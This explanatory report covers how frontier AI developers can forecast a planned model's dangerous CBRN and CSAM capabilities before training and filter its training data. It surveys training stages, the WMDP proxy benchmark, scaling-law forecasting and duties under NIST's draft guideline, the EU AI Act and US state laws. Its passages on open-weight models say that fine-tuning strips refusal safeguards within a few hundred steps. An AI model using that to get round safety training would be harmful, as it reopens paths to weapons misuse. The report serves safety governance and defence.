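# Estimating dangerous capabilities before training and filtering training data: duties of frontier AI developers

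## How a model is trained, and where the two measures come in

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these models' abilities are dangerous in the wrong hands. Much of the safety work comes late, when developers test a finished model, train it to refuse certain requests and monitor how customers use it. Developers can take two measures before there is a model to test. They can estimate which dangerous capabilities a planned model will have, and they can remove hazardous or illegal material from its training data. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), recommends such forecasts and lists data filtering among its example safeguards. The harms at issue here are child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and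 help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

### From raw data to a released model

A language model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. Training sets those numbers. Developers cut text into tokens, pieces roughly the length of a short word, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After each batch of text a program shifts the weights slightly so as to lower the quantity

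−Σ log p(next token | the tokens before it),

which is small when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that really followed. Nobody picks out the facts that the model should learn. Predicting the next word of a virology paper takes some virology, and the model acquires it in the same way as it acquires French grammar. Image generators learn from captioned pictures instead; in the commonest method the developer adds noise to a picture and trains the model to take it away again. Either way the abilities come from regularities in the data, which is why removing data might remove an ability.

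Most developers keep the details of their training private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of a model with 32 billion parameters in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The model is small by frontier standards, but its training followed the usual order.

Data collection comes first. The Olmo team assembled about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned web pages, academic PDFs, computer code and other text, then drew a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens from this pool. Developers already filter heavily at this stage to remove duplicates and poor text. The same curation can also remove examples that contain dangerous knowledge, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by over 100 experts.

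Pretraining is the main run over this web-scale data. Olmo 3's pretraining covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 44 days, most of them on 1,024 GPUs (the specialised chips developers use to train models). Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not yet behave like an assistant.

Midtraining follows, a much shorter run on selected data that some researchers call annealing. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as using less computation than pretraining but more than post-training. Olmo 3 was midtrained on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question-answering, less than 2 per cent of the amount used in pretraining. It was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens that included long documents, many of them scientific papers. Midtraining matters more than its small size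 suggests. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo model, says the stage is meant to add new knowledge and patch weak capabilities.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers train the model on example answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards good outputs. They also train it to refuse harmful requests at this stage. Post-training took the Olmo team about nine days, bringing the total to 56 days and about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

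At release, the developer decides how people will access the model. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests, usually with software that screens inputs and outputs, or it can publish the weights.

### Where the estimate and the filter belong

A capability estimate is the developer's forecast, made before training, of what the planned model will be able to do, including how uncertain that forecast is. The developer should make it before committing to a model size, a dataset and a computing budget, while the plan is still easy to change. The estimate also gives the people who prepare the data a reason to look for some topics and leave others alone. Filtering has to happen later, and more than once, because each training stage brings in its own data.

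| Stage | Capability estimate | Data filter |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | First forecast, from the intended size, data and computation | Choice of topics to withhold |
| Data collection | Revision if the data plan changes | Main filter, over the web-scale dataset |
| Pretraining | Tests on intermediate versions, as a check on the forecast | None: the model learns from whatever got through |
| Midtraining | Further tests on intermediate versions | Another filter, over the selected data |
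| Post-training | Tests of actual capabilities replace the forecast | Another filter, over example answers and prompts |
| Release | Evidence of real misuse, for the next model's forecast | None |

Two entries in the table are easy to get wrong in practice, the filter at midtraining and the scope of the forecast. A team that filters its web crawl but adds an unfiltered collection of scientific papers at midtraining has probably undone part of its work, because much dual-use biology appears in papers and developers use this stage to add knowledge. A forecast that covers only the pretraining run will miss gains made later. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from making models larger. In a modest example of this, Ettinger and colleagues continued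 reinforcement learning for another 21 days after the first release and got a better model from the same base.

Both measures lose most of their use once training is over. Developers no longer need a forecast, because they can learn more by testing the model itself. Removing knowledge becomes much harder, because what the model learned from a document is spread across weights that it also uses for everything else. The thorough remedy is to clean the data and train again, but for Olmo 3 the stages up to the end of midtraining and long-document training took 47 of the 56 days. Developers can more quickly train the model to refuse, or apply "machine unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress a body of knowledge. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) concludes from earlier research that it is difficult for these post-training methods to change a model's internal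 knowledge deeply enough to stop later training from bringing it back.

### Two hazards and two reasons to filter

CBRN misuse means deliberately using a model to help design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The worry is mostly about novices who want to do harm but lack the training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help such people.

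Hardly any of the text that could give a model this ability is illegal. Some of it is classified or under export control, but most is ordinary science, such as papers on how viruses spread, methods for editing genomes, and toxicology textbooks. This material is dual-use, meaning that it can help both a vaccine laboratory and an attacker. A developer may lawfully hold all of it and might keep it for other purposes. The filter is meant to withhold a capability, so it should be judged by what the trained model can do. A filter that misses a few hazardous documents has still worked if the model cannot answer the questions that matter. It has failed if the model can piece the knowledge together from the remaining text, even if the filter removed every document on its list.

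CSAM is material that depicts the sexual abuse or sexual exploitation of children. Knowingly possessing it is a crime in the United States, the United Kingdom and most other countries, and each image of a real child is a record of abuse. A developer that copies large parts of the web can collect such files unintentionally. It must remove them whatever the model would have learned from them, including a single image among billions that may have no measurable effect on an image generator. The developer has to check the dataset to confirm removal, because testing the finished model cannot establish it.

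People also misuse image generators to produce new CSAM, which is a matter of the model's capabilities. Developers have reason to prevent this too, but it is a separate aim. Keeping illegal files out of the dataset is not enough to achieve it, because a generator can combine things it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

### Why open weights raise the stakes

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and alter. Researchers can study such models directly, and users can run them on private data without sending anything to a company. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues put open-weight models only six to twelve months behind closed ones.

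A developer that discovers a weakness in a closed model can change the screening software, ban an account or withdraw the model. None of this works on a copy on someone else's computer. The developer cannot recall the copy or see what its owner does with it, and the owner can leave out any screening software. Only what the developer built into the weights remains, and the owner can change that too by training the model further (fine-tuning).

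Doing so takes little computing. Every defence of this kind in the earlier work that O'Brien and colleagues surveyed failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of text. On their own models of 6.9 billion parameters, an attack of roughly 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so several hundred steps would take about an hour. Safeguards can also fail when the user means no harm. EleutherAI, the non-profit laboratory that led the research, describes in its plain-language article *Deep Ignorance* post-training safeguards that broke down when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text unrelated to weapons.

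This is the best argument for filtering the training data. Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's tendency to refuse, but an attacker who wants to add knowledge the model never had must first find good material and then train the model on it. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models resisted much longer than others, though not indefinitely. The estimate also matters more for open models, because a developer that underestimates a closed model's capabilities can tighten access afterwards, but a developer that has published the weights cannot. Open image generators have already become tools for producing illegal content, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*.

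### Measuring hazardous knowledge, filters and risk

Researchers need to test whether a filter has kept weapons knowledge out of a model, but a public exam on how to build a biological weapon would itself be a hazard. They therefore test proxy knowledge, which is related to a hazard but not itself hazardous. The standard set of questions comes from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), where WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, at a cost of over $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous information, and the experts removed sensitive and export-controlled material.

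WMDP-Bio, the biological part of WMDP, has about 1,200 questions with four options each. Its topics include dual-use virology, the history of bioterrorism, reverse genetics (building a virus from its genetic sequence) and viral vectors (modified viruses that carry genes into cells). A typical question, which any gene-therapy student should be able to answer, asks which vector works in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

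A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to know the more advanced material that depends on it, unless someone supplies the missing text with the question. A model with a high score may still be useless to an attacker, who also needs practical laboratory skill and help with problems that no exam covers. A middling score may not reflect any knowledge of biology. Random guessing gives 25 per cent, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives 46 per cent. They therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also built a 1,076-question version in which the model rates each answer separately and cannot compare them.

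A filter's recall is the share of hazardous items that it catches, and its precision is the share of removed items that are hazardous. Suppose a dataset has one million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous. A filter that catches 900 of them has a recall of 90 per cent. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless documents, or 9,990, it removes 10,890 documents and its precision is about 8 per cent. Precision can be this low even for a reasonably good filter, because when hazardous documents are rare, a small error rate on the harmless ones can produce more wrong removals than correct ones.

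A stricter filter setting usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the two hazards call for different settings. For weapons-related text, every false alarm removes some legitimate science from the training data, so a developer has to decide how much biology to give up to catch the last few hazardous documents. For CSAM, finding one more illegal file is well worth losing some innocent pictures. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because it depends on items that nobody has found. In the invented dataset, a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about ten hazardous ones, too few for a reliable estimate of recall.

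Marginal risk, finally, is the risk that a model adds to what search engines, textbooks and existing tools already offer. If risk is the probability of a harm times its size, then

marginal risk = (probability × harm, with the model) − (probability × harm, without it).

A model that recites a fact from the first page of search results adds almost nothing by this measure, even if the transcript looks alarming. A model that tells a novice why an experiment keeps failing may add a good deal. The same reasoning limits what a filter can achieve. O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model could look up the missing knowledge with a search tool, a person could use the tool directly, so the model probably offers little extra help.

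The risk a model adds depends on what counts as already available. The U.S. AI Safety Institute includes existing models in the baseline, which is reasonable for judging one release, since an attacker can use those models too. But the baseline then rises with every release. If ten successive models each add 0.3 percentage points to the chance of an attack, each increase looks unimportant, but together they add three points. Comparison with a baseline does not apply to CSAM in a dataset, because a file is equally illegal however many other copies exist.

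## Which guidelines, laws and pledges ask for them

No law in the United States or the European Union explicitly requires developers both to forecast a model's dangerous capabilities and to filter its training data to limit them. The most complete recommendation on forecasting is in a voluntary American guideline that exists only in draft. EU law requires developers to predict how much computation they will use, which is much easier than predicting a model's capabilities. Several texts mention filtering, nearly always as one of a list of safeguards developers may choose from. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is the exception, because criminal law already forbids anyone to keep it knowingly.

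### The American guideline, NIST AI 800-1

The U.S. AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards. The institute published a first draft of its guideline, AI 800-1, in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both drafts address developers of "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could give serious help with, for example, a CBRN weapon or a cyberattack. Each practice comes with recommendations for following it and a list of documents that would show that the developer did.

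Practice 1.3 of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft guidelines asks developers to estimate a model's "capabilities of concern" before developing it, by comparing the planned model with existing models whose capabilities have been measured. It suggests documenting both the estimate and later measurements of the finished model. Anyone with access to these records could check how accurate the estimate was.

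In the U.S. AI Safety Institute's second draft, developers first predict a planned model's capabilities from proxy models, which are similar models already deployed (Practice 1.1). Before training, they also write threat profiles, each describing who might misuse the model, for which tasks and with what harm (Practice 1.2). They then assess the likelihood and impact of each threat, compared with what attackers can do already (Practice 1.3), and choose safeguards to match (Practice 2.1). This order is better than the first draft's, in which developers listed the threats first and estimated capabilities last, because it is hard to know which threats deserve attention without some idea of what the model will do.

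The second draft weakened the documentation requirements, though. For the forecast, it lists only the proxy models, the relevant capabilities and the expected difference between those models and the new one. Test results on the finished model fall under a separate practice. Developers need to compare predictions with outcomes only for earlier risk assessments of proxy models, and only "when and if relevant and accessible".

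The institute softened two other passages. Under Practice 2.1 of the first draft, developers would set a level of risk they would consider unacceptable for each threat profile. In the second draft, they match safeguards to expected capabilities and consider the organisation's own "risk tolerances". The first draft's list of safeguards also ended with the option not to develop a dangerous model. The second keeps a heading about stopping development, but the text beneath it mentions only changing the plan or delaying the work.

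Filtering appears in an appendix of example safeguards, not as a practice in either draft. The appendix suggests removing data that could give a model capabilities useful for misuse, "such as biological sequence data, or known CSAM/NCII images" (NCII is non-consensual intimate imagery). Biological sequence data are strings of letters that record DNA, RNA or proteins, and they matter most to models that design or analyse molecules. For a chatbot, papers and protocols in ordinary prose are probably at least as important. The second draft's appendix on chemical and biological risk comes a little closer to covering these with "viral and toxin data", but warns that models may generalise to the missing topics anyway.

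The guideline therefore leads developers to filtering only indirectly. If a developer forecasts that its next model will be good at troubleshooting virology experiments, Practice 2.1 calls for a suitable safeguard, which could be a data filter or software that screens users' questions. Only the filter would be useful for an open-weight model, but the institute does not point this out. Under Practice 7.1, developers that filter should publish their criteria "when possible".

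The guideline recommends checking training data for CSAM, but it may not apply to some of the developers with the most reason to do so. Its definition covers large models with a wide range of uses. The first draft gives some image generators as examples of models outside its scope, and the second excludes smaller, specialised models in general.

### What commenters objected to

Critics of the first draft generally liked the idea of an early estimate but wanted more guidance on how to make one. The Federation of American Scientists praised risk assessment before development in its *Public Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document*, but said that Practice 1.3 gave little direction on how to compare models. It also wanted developers to consider "available affordances", the tools, information and outside systems that a model can use. A model may be more dangerous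 with access to laboratory equipment, for example. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, asked for advice on making risk estimates and for a recommendation that developers validate them.

The institute partly addressed this in its second draft. Its forecasting recommendations grew from four to seven, and now include collecting evidence of real misuse and possibly letting experts experiment with partly trained versions of a model. The draft still gives no method for predicting a larger model's capabilities from a proxy model's test results. This gap may reflect the state of the science more than careless drafting, since the institute warned in the same draft that data, computation and parameter counts have "limited precision" as guides to capability.

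The second draft changed much less on filtering and kept the filtering example word for word. The Federation of American Scientists had found the advice on safer training notably thin compared with the advice on security and detecting misuse. It had suggested referring developers to NIST's separate profile for generative AI, which covers documenting how they curate training data and setting policies for data collection and quality. Schuett and colleagues had proposed adding "data auditing" to the list of safeguards, as a way to find harmful material in datasets.

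Opinions differed on risk thresholds, which are fixed limits on the estimated probability and severity of harm. Schuett and colleagues argued that developers should not decide on release by comparing their estimates with such limits. They wanted room for capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do and which safeguards it would then need. After the institute dropped its instruction to set risk thresholds, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) listed the subject first among five requested changes. For this report's two measures, capability thresholds seem more practical because a developer can compare a forecast with one directly, whereas a risk threshold also requires guesses about how many attackers there are and what they want.

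Other objections concerned who the guideline was for and who should do the work. Schuett and colleagues counted at least 180 publicly released models that met the size and training criteria, and thought few if any of them posed serious risks. They suggested stating that models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations are likely to be in scope. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended separating predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those of chatbots. That distinction matters for estimates made before training, because a developer knows more about its training plan than about how people will use the model.

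The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, commented on the second draft and urged developers to involve independent experts when they write threat profiles, because employees have an interest in the outcome. It also wanted NIST to state the purpose of each recommended document. A capability estimate written for an internal decision can contain sensitive details that a published version could not, and a document meant for all readers may be too vague to help any of them.

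### A draft without a final version

According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the second draft drew on feedback from more than 70 experts. A further comment period closed on 15 March 2025, the last event in the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America*. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page last updated in January 2025, lists only the second draft. Other evidence suggests that NIST has abandoned the guideline, though neither record proves it. NIST has since published later-numbered papers in the same series, AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. President Trump also revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the draft's stated foundations, five days after the draft came out.

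In June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more emphasis on national security and American competitiveness, according to *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025). It has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the center had a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent leader, and that it had stopped publishing its research. Developers can still use the draft as a checklist, and auditors can ask whether they did, but nobody can enforce it.

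### The European Union's law and code

The EU's AI Act binds any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission asked developers to estimate the number of operations before the large pretraining run begins.

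For a standard language model the estimate takes one line:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Pretraining Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, on 5.5 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a tenth of the threshold. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would just cross it.

This calculation is the same whether the text is about virology or cooking. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in how well they answer questions about weapons, so the notification is a poor substitute for a capability estimate. The Act encourages such an estimate in one case. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model, despite crossing the threshold, exceptionally poses no systemic risk. To argue this before training, the developer will need evidence about the model's likely capabilities.

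Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not require developers to forecast capabilities before training or to filter training data. Annex XI requires developers to document how they curated their training data, giving cleaning and filtering as examples, and the Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. Because this is a duty to keep records, a developer that removed nothing could comply by recording that. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the documentation duty does not cover many smaller open-weight models.

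Developers can show that they meet their obligations by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers of systemic-risk models who do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. This gives the code more weight than NIST's draft. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta declined.

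The code's Safety and Security chapter contains something closer to a capability forecast. Signatories define tiers of systemic risk and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. These estimates give dates, but a team planning a particular model knows roughly when training will start and needs to know what the model will be able to do.

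The chapter's first example of a safety mitigation is filtering and cleaning training data. It cites data that might teach a model undesirable tendencies, such as written reasoning that misrepresents how a model reached its answer. Signatories must also assess CBRN risk, so a developer could well decide to filter weapons-related text, but the code leaves that choice to the developer.

### State law, and the older law on CSAM

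California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. It applies from the start of training and counts the computation a developer intends to use. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, for instance by giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, and how they reduce the risk. Under the law, companies review these assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, so they can wait until the model is finished to test it. SB 53 has no clause on filtering training data.

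It does, however, require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company writes that it will forecast CBRN capabilities before every major training run, or remove certain papers from its data, California's attorney general can enforce that commitment. The company may later amend the framework to promise less, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. The risk of penalties gives companies some reason to keep their original commitments vague.

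New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. Like SB 53, it relies on published frameworks and incident reports, and it lets developers decide whether to forecast capabilities before training and whether to filter training data.

The law on child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is older and much stricter. A developer that finds such material in a dataset must remove it, but it is less clear whether a developer must search for it. Where the offence depends on knowledge, a developer may feel legally safer if it never checks its data, at least until someone tells it what the data contain. Pledges organised by Thorn, a child-protection charity, go further than the law on searching for CSAM.

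### Pledges and company policies

Britain's technology department published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* in 2023, ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The paper listed nine practices, including data input controls and audits to find and remove training data likely to give a model dangerous capabilities. It addressed filtering more directly than most later documents, but it created no obligations and is now mainly of historical interest.

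At the Seoul summit in 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess risks across a model's life, including before and during training "as appropriate". As the Federation of American Scientists noted, the companies also promised not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. To keep that promise, a company needs some idea of what a model will do before developing it. The commitments contain no promise to filter training data.

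The companies' own frameworks set out which capabilities would call for stronger safeguards and how staff will test for them. They rely more on frequent testing than on forecasts made before training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires safeguards before release for "High" capabilities and during development for "Critical" ones. Because the second requirement applies before the model is finished, it gives OpenAI a reason to estimate capabilities early.

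The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came closest to asking for a forecast. It called for informal predictions of whether further training would raise a model's test results before the next full round of testing. But these predictions started from a model that already existed, and Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026. None of the three versions described here required the company to filter its training data.

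### The duties side by side

| Source | Legal force | Estimation duty | Filtering duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal law on CSAM | Binding | None | Implied: developers may not knowingly keep the files |
| EU AI Act | Binding | Explicit for computation; only implied for capabilities | None; certain developers must document how they curated their data |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Implied at most; testing after training can suffice | None, unless the developer's own framework promises it |
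| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Implied at most, as in California | None specified |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; a recognised way to show compliance | Explicit: when models will pass the next risk tier | Optional: an example of a mitigation |
| NIST AI 800-1 | Voluntary, second draft | Explicit: dangerous capabilities, before training | Optional: an example of a mitigation |
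| UK *Emerging Processes* paper | Voluntary, historical | Implied by its advice to prepare for new risks | Explicit proposal for data controls and audits |
| Seoul commitments | Public pledge | Explicit for risks before training, "as appropriate"; implied for capabilities | None |
| Company frameworks (versions described above) | Company policy; SB 53 can make a published framework enforceable | Mostly implied; the companies rely on repeated testing | None |

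## Estimating dangerous capabilities before training begins

NIST's voluntary draft gives the order of work for a capability estimate. The mathematics comes from separate research, largely meant to help companies plan expensive training runs. Together the two give a procedure of seven steps:

1. Choose proxy models (Practice 1.1).
2. Compute the planned run's effective compute relative to the proxies.
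3. Extrapolate the proxies' test results to the planned model, with a range.
4. Write threat profiles (Practice 1.2).
5. Assess the likelihood and impact of each threat (Practice 1.3).
6. Match the results to mitigations (Practice 2.1).
7. Record the forecast, and the reasons for it, before training starts.

### Choosing proxy models

A developer's own previous model is usually the best proxy for a planned model, because the developer knows its data and training computation and can test a version without safeguards. The U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends prioritizing models that many people have used and studied, because there is evidence of their real misuse as well as test scores. It also suggests looking at some less similar models. If a much weaker model already gives worrying help with a task, the planned one very probably will too.

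Other companies' models are harder to use as proxies, because an outsider sees only the version with safeguards and can mistake a refusal for ignorance. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) describes a test of four models on open-ended versions of WMDP's chemistry questions. GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests, while o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 10 to 15 per cent. Yet o1's accuracy was 70 to 75 per cent, level with GPT-4o's and well above that of the other two. An outsider judging by refusals would have wrongly grouped o1 with the two less accurate models. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, so it gives a lower bound on what a model could do without its safeguards.

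For CSAM, the proxies may be enough to make the forecast without calculation. If people have used an existing image generator to make such material, and the planned one will produce more realistic pictures from similar data, the developer should assume that people can misuse the new one in the same way. The developer cannot lawfully test this by trying to generate CSAM. The U.S. AI Safety Institute gives a model's ability to generate explicit videos of adults as an example of partial evidence for this capability.

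### Computing the effective compute

The formula in the previous section, 6 × parameters × training tokens, gives a run's raw computation. It takes no account of better training methods, which let a newer model reach the same performance with less computation. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training computation × gain in algorithmic efficiency.

The gain is the computation the old recipe needs to reach a given level of performance, divided by the computation the new recipe needs. The developer can measure it by training small models with both recipes. If a planned run will use five times the computation of the proxy, and the new recipe reaches the same loss with half the computation, the planned run has ten times the proxy's effective compute.

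An effective compute figure is meaningful only relative to a reference model and a measure of performance. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) gives "4× effective compute relative to GPT-4 test loss" as an example of a complete statement, and warns that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the chosen measure does. Test loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a training recipe that improves it by 10 per cent might improve a model's performance in virology by much more, or not at all.

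A developer might be tempted to use a published rate of progress instead of doing the trial runs. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) did something similar, combining 300,000-fold growth in the computation used in the largest experiments with an estimated 25-fold gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the computation needed to reach a given performance halved roughly every eight months. At that rate, a developer whose proxy was 16 months old would multiply by four to account for the efficiency gained since then.

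*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold relative to the LSTM, an older type of network. The switch from LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models, could account for a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and data for another 3.7-fold. Together these make up 88 per cent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. A developer whose proxy is a well-balanced transformer already has both improvements and must not count them again.

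Distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, causes the opposite error. *GATE* (2025), which models the economics of AI automation, points out that distillation reproduces the abilities of top models at much lower cost, and that effective compute does not distinguish these savings from advances at the frontier. A small distilled model can therefore be more capable than its training computation suggests. A developer planning a distilled model should use the larger model as a proxy for its capabilities.

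### Extrapolating to the planned model

*Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025) divides the mathematical methods into two families. Some predict the loss first and convert it into a test score, while others predict the score directly from the amount of computation. In practice, a developer can draw on five kinds of evidence.

| Method | What it needs | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
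| Scaling law for loss | Several well-tuned runs of increasing size | The planned run keeps the same data and recipe |
| Small trial runs, scored on the hazard test | The same recipe at smaller scale | The small models score clearly above chance |
| Curves across released models | Scores and training computation for many models | Other models of similar size exist |
| Trend in a capability index | Index values and release dates | The planned model will be near the frontier |
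| Expert forecasts | Specialists in the science, in security and in AI | No suitable test exists, or the question concerns real use |

**Scaling laws.** A scaling law describes how a model's loss falls as training computation grows:

L = L0 + a·C^(−b).

Here L is the average loss per token, C is the computation, and L0 is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The developer estimates L0, a and b from smaller runs. On a graph of log(L − L0) against log C, the runs should lie on a straight line with slope −b.

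The law follows from a more detailed one, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, take as their starting point:

L = L0 + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Computation is proportional to N × D, so for a fixed budget a larger model means less data. The best split satisfies αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Both terms then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), which gives b = αβ/(α+β). If α and β were both 0.3, b would be 0.15, and ten times the computation would cut the removable part of the loss by about 29 per cent.

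Lourie and colleagues fitted such laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of 268 million. The result depended mostly on how thoroughly they tuned settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With four combinations of settings per model size, they could see no law, and they needed 256 to fit an accurate one. The laws held for about a factor of ten beyond the data. Further out, forecasts depend increasingly on L0, and estimates of L0 varied widely between samples of runs.

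A developer could forecast a model's loss perfectly and still not know whether the model can troubleshoot a virology experiment. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, but only if they were trained on the same data. Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship no longer holds when the data changes, and filtering changes the data. A forecast based on unfiltered runs therefore applies only to the unfiltered model, and a developer that wants to know what the model will do after filtering needs trial runs with the filter in place.

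**Small trial runs.** Instead of measuring the loss, a developer can give its small models the hazard test itself. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that accuracy Q on many common tests follows

−log Q = A/C^α.

Their 130 experiments included models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted the curve to the smaller runs and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much computation. Across twelve tests, the average error was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics. They argue that predicting the score directly works better than predicting the loss first and then the score from the loss, because the two-step method adds the errors of two fits.

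This is encouraging, but none of the twelve tests concerned weapons, and the largest run used less than a hundredth of the computation at which the EU presumes systemic risk. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of 46 tasks, so a developer has to check that results on its own test also improve predictably.

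Hard tests are also a problem because small models' scores on them may be mostly noise. Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored less than five percentage points above chance for this reason, and on a demanding test of laboratory skill, every small trial model may fall into this group. One remedy is to sample many answers to each question, so that rare successes show up. According to *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, researchers have used this approach to make accurate forecasts for models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Another is to fine-tune the small models on the task, which makes the ability appear earlier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that this can predict whether an ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times as much computation. For CBRN work, the developer should fine-tune on a harmless stand-in,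 because fine-tuning on the real task would build the capability it wants to avoid.

**Curves across released models.** A developer that cannot afford trial runs can use other people's models. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for about 7,000 model versions and fitted an S-shaped curve for each of six tests:

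score = floor + height × σ(k + s·log₁₀C), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The curve is fitted to the 98th percentile, the score that only 2 per cent of models with a given pretraining budget exceed. This is sensible for estimating misuse, since an attacker can pick the best version available. For a budget of 10²⁴ operations, about the amount used for Olmo 3, the curve gives a score of 42 per cent on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

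On four of the six tests, curves fitted to older models also described the next generation well, but on difficult mathematics newer models kept exceeding the curve. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already come close to the curve on a test of knowledge, whereas post-training adds much more on mathematics and instruction-following. If dangerous capabilities follow the same pattern, pretraining computation should predict scores on a knowledge test such as WMDP-Bio better than it predicts skill at working out why an experiment failed.

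Zhang and colleagues tested their forecasts on new models within the range of computation they had already seen, so the results give the largest developers little evidence of how accurate such forecasts would be for a model larger than any before it.

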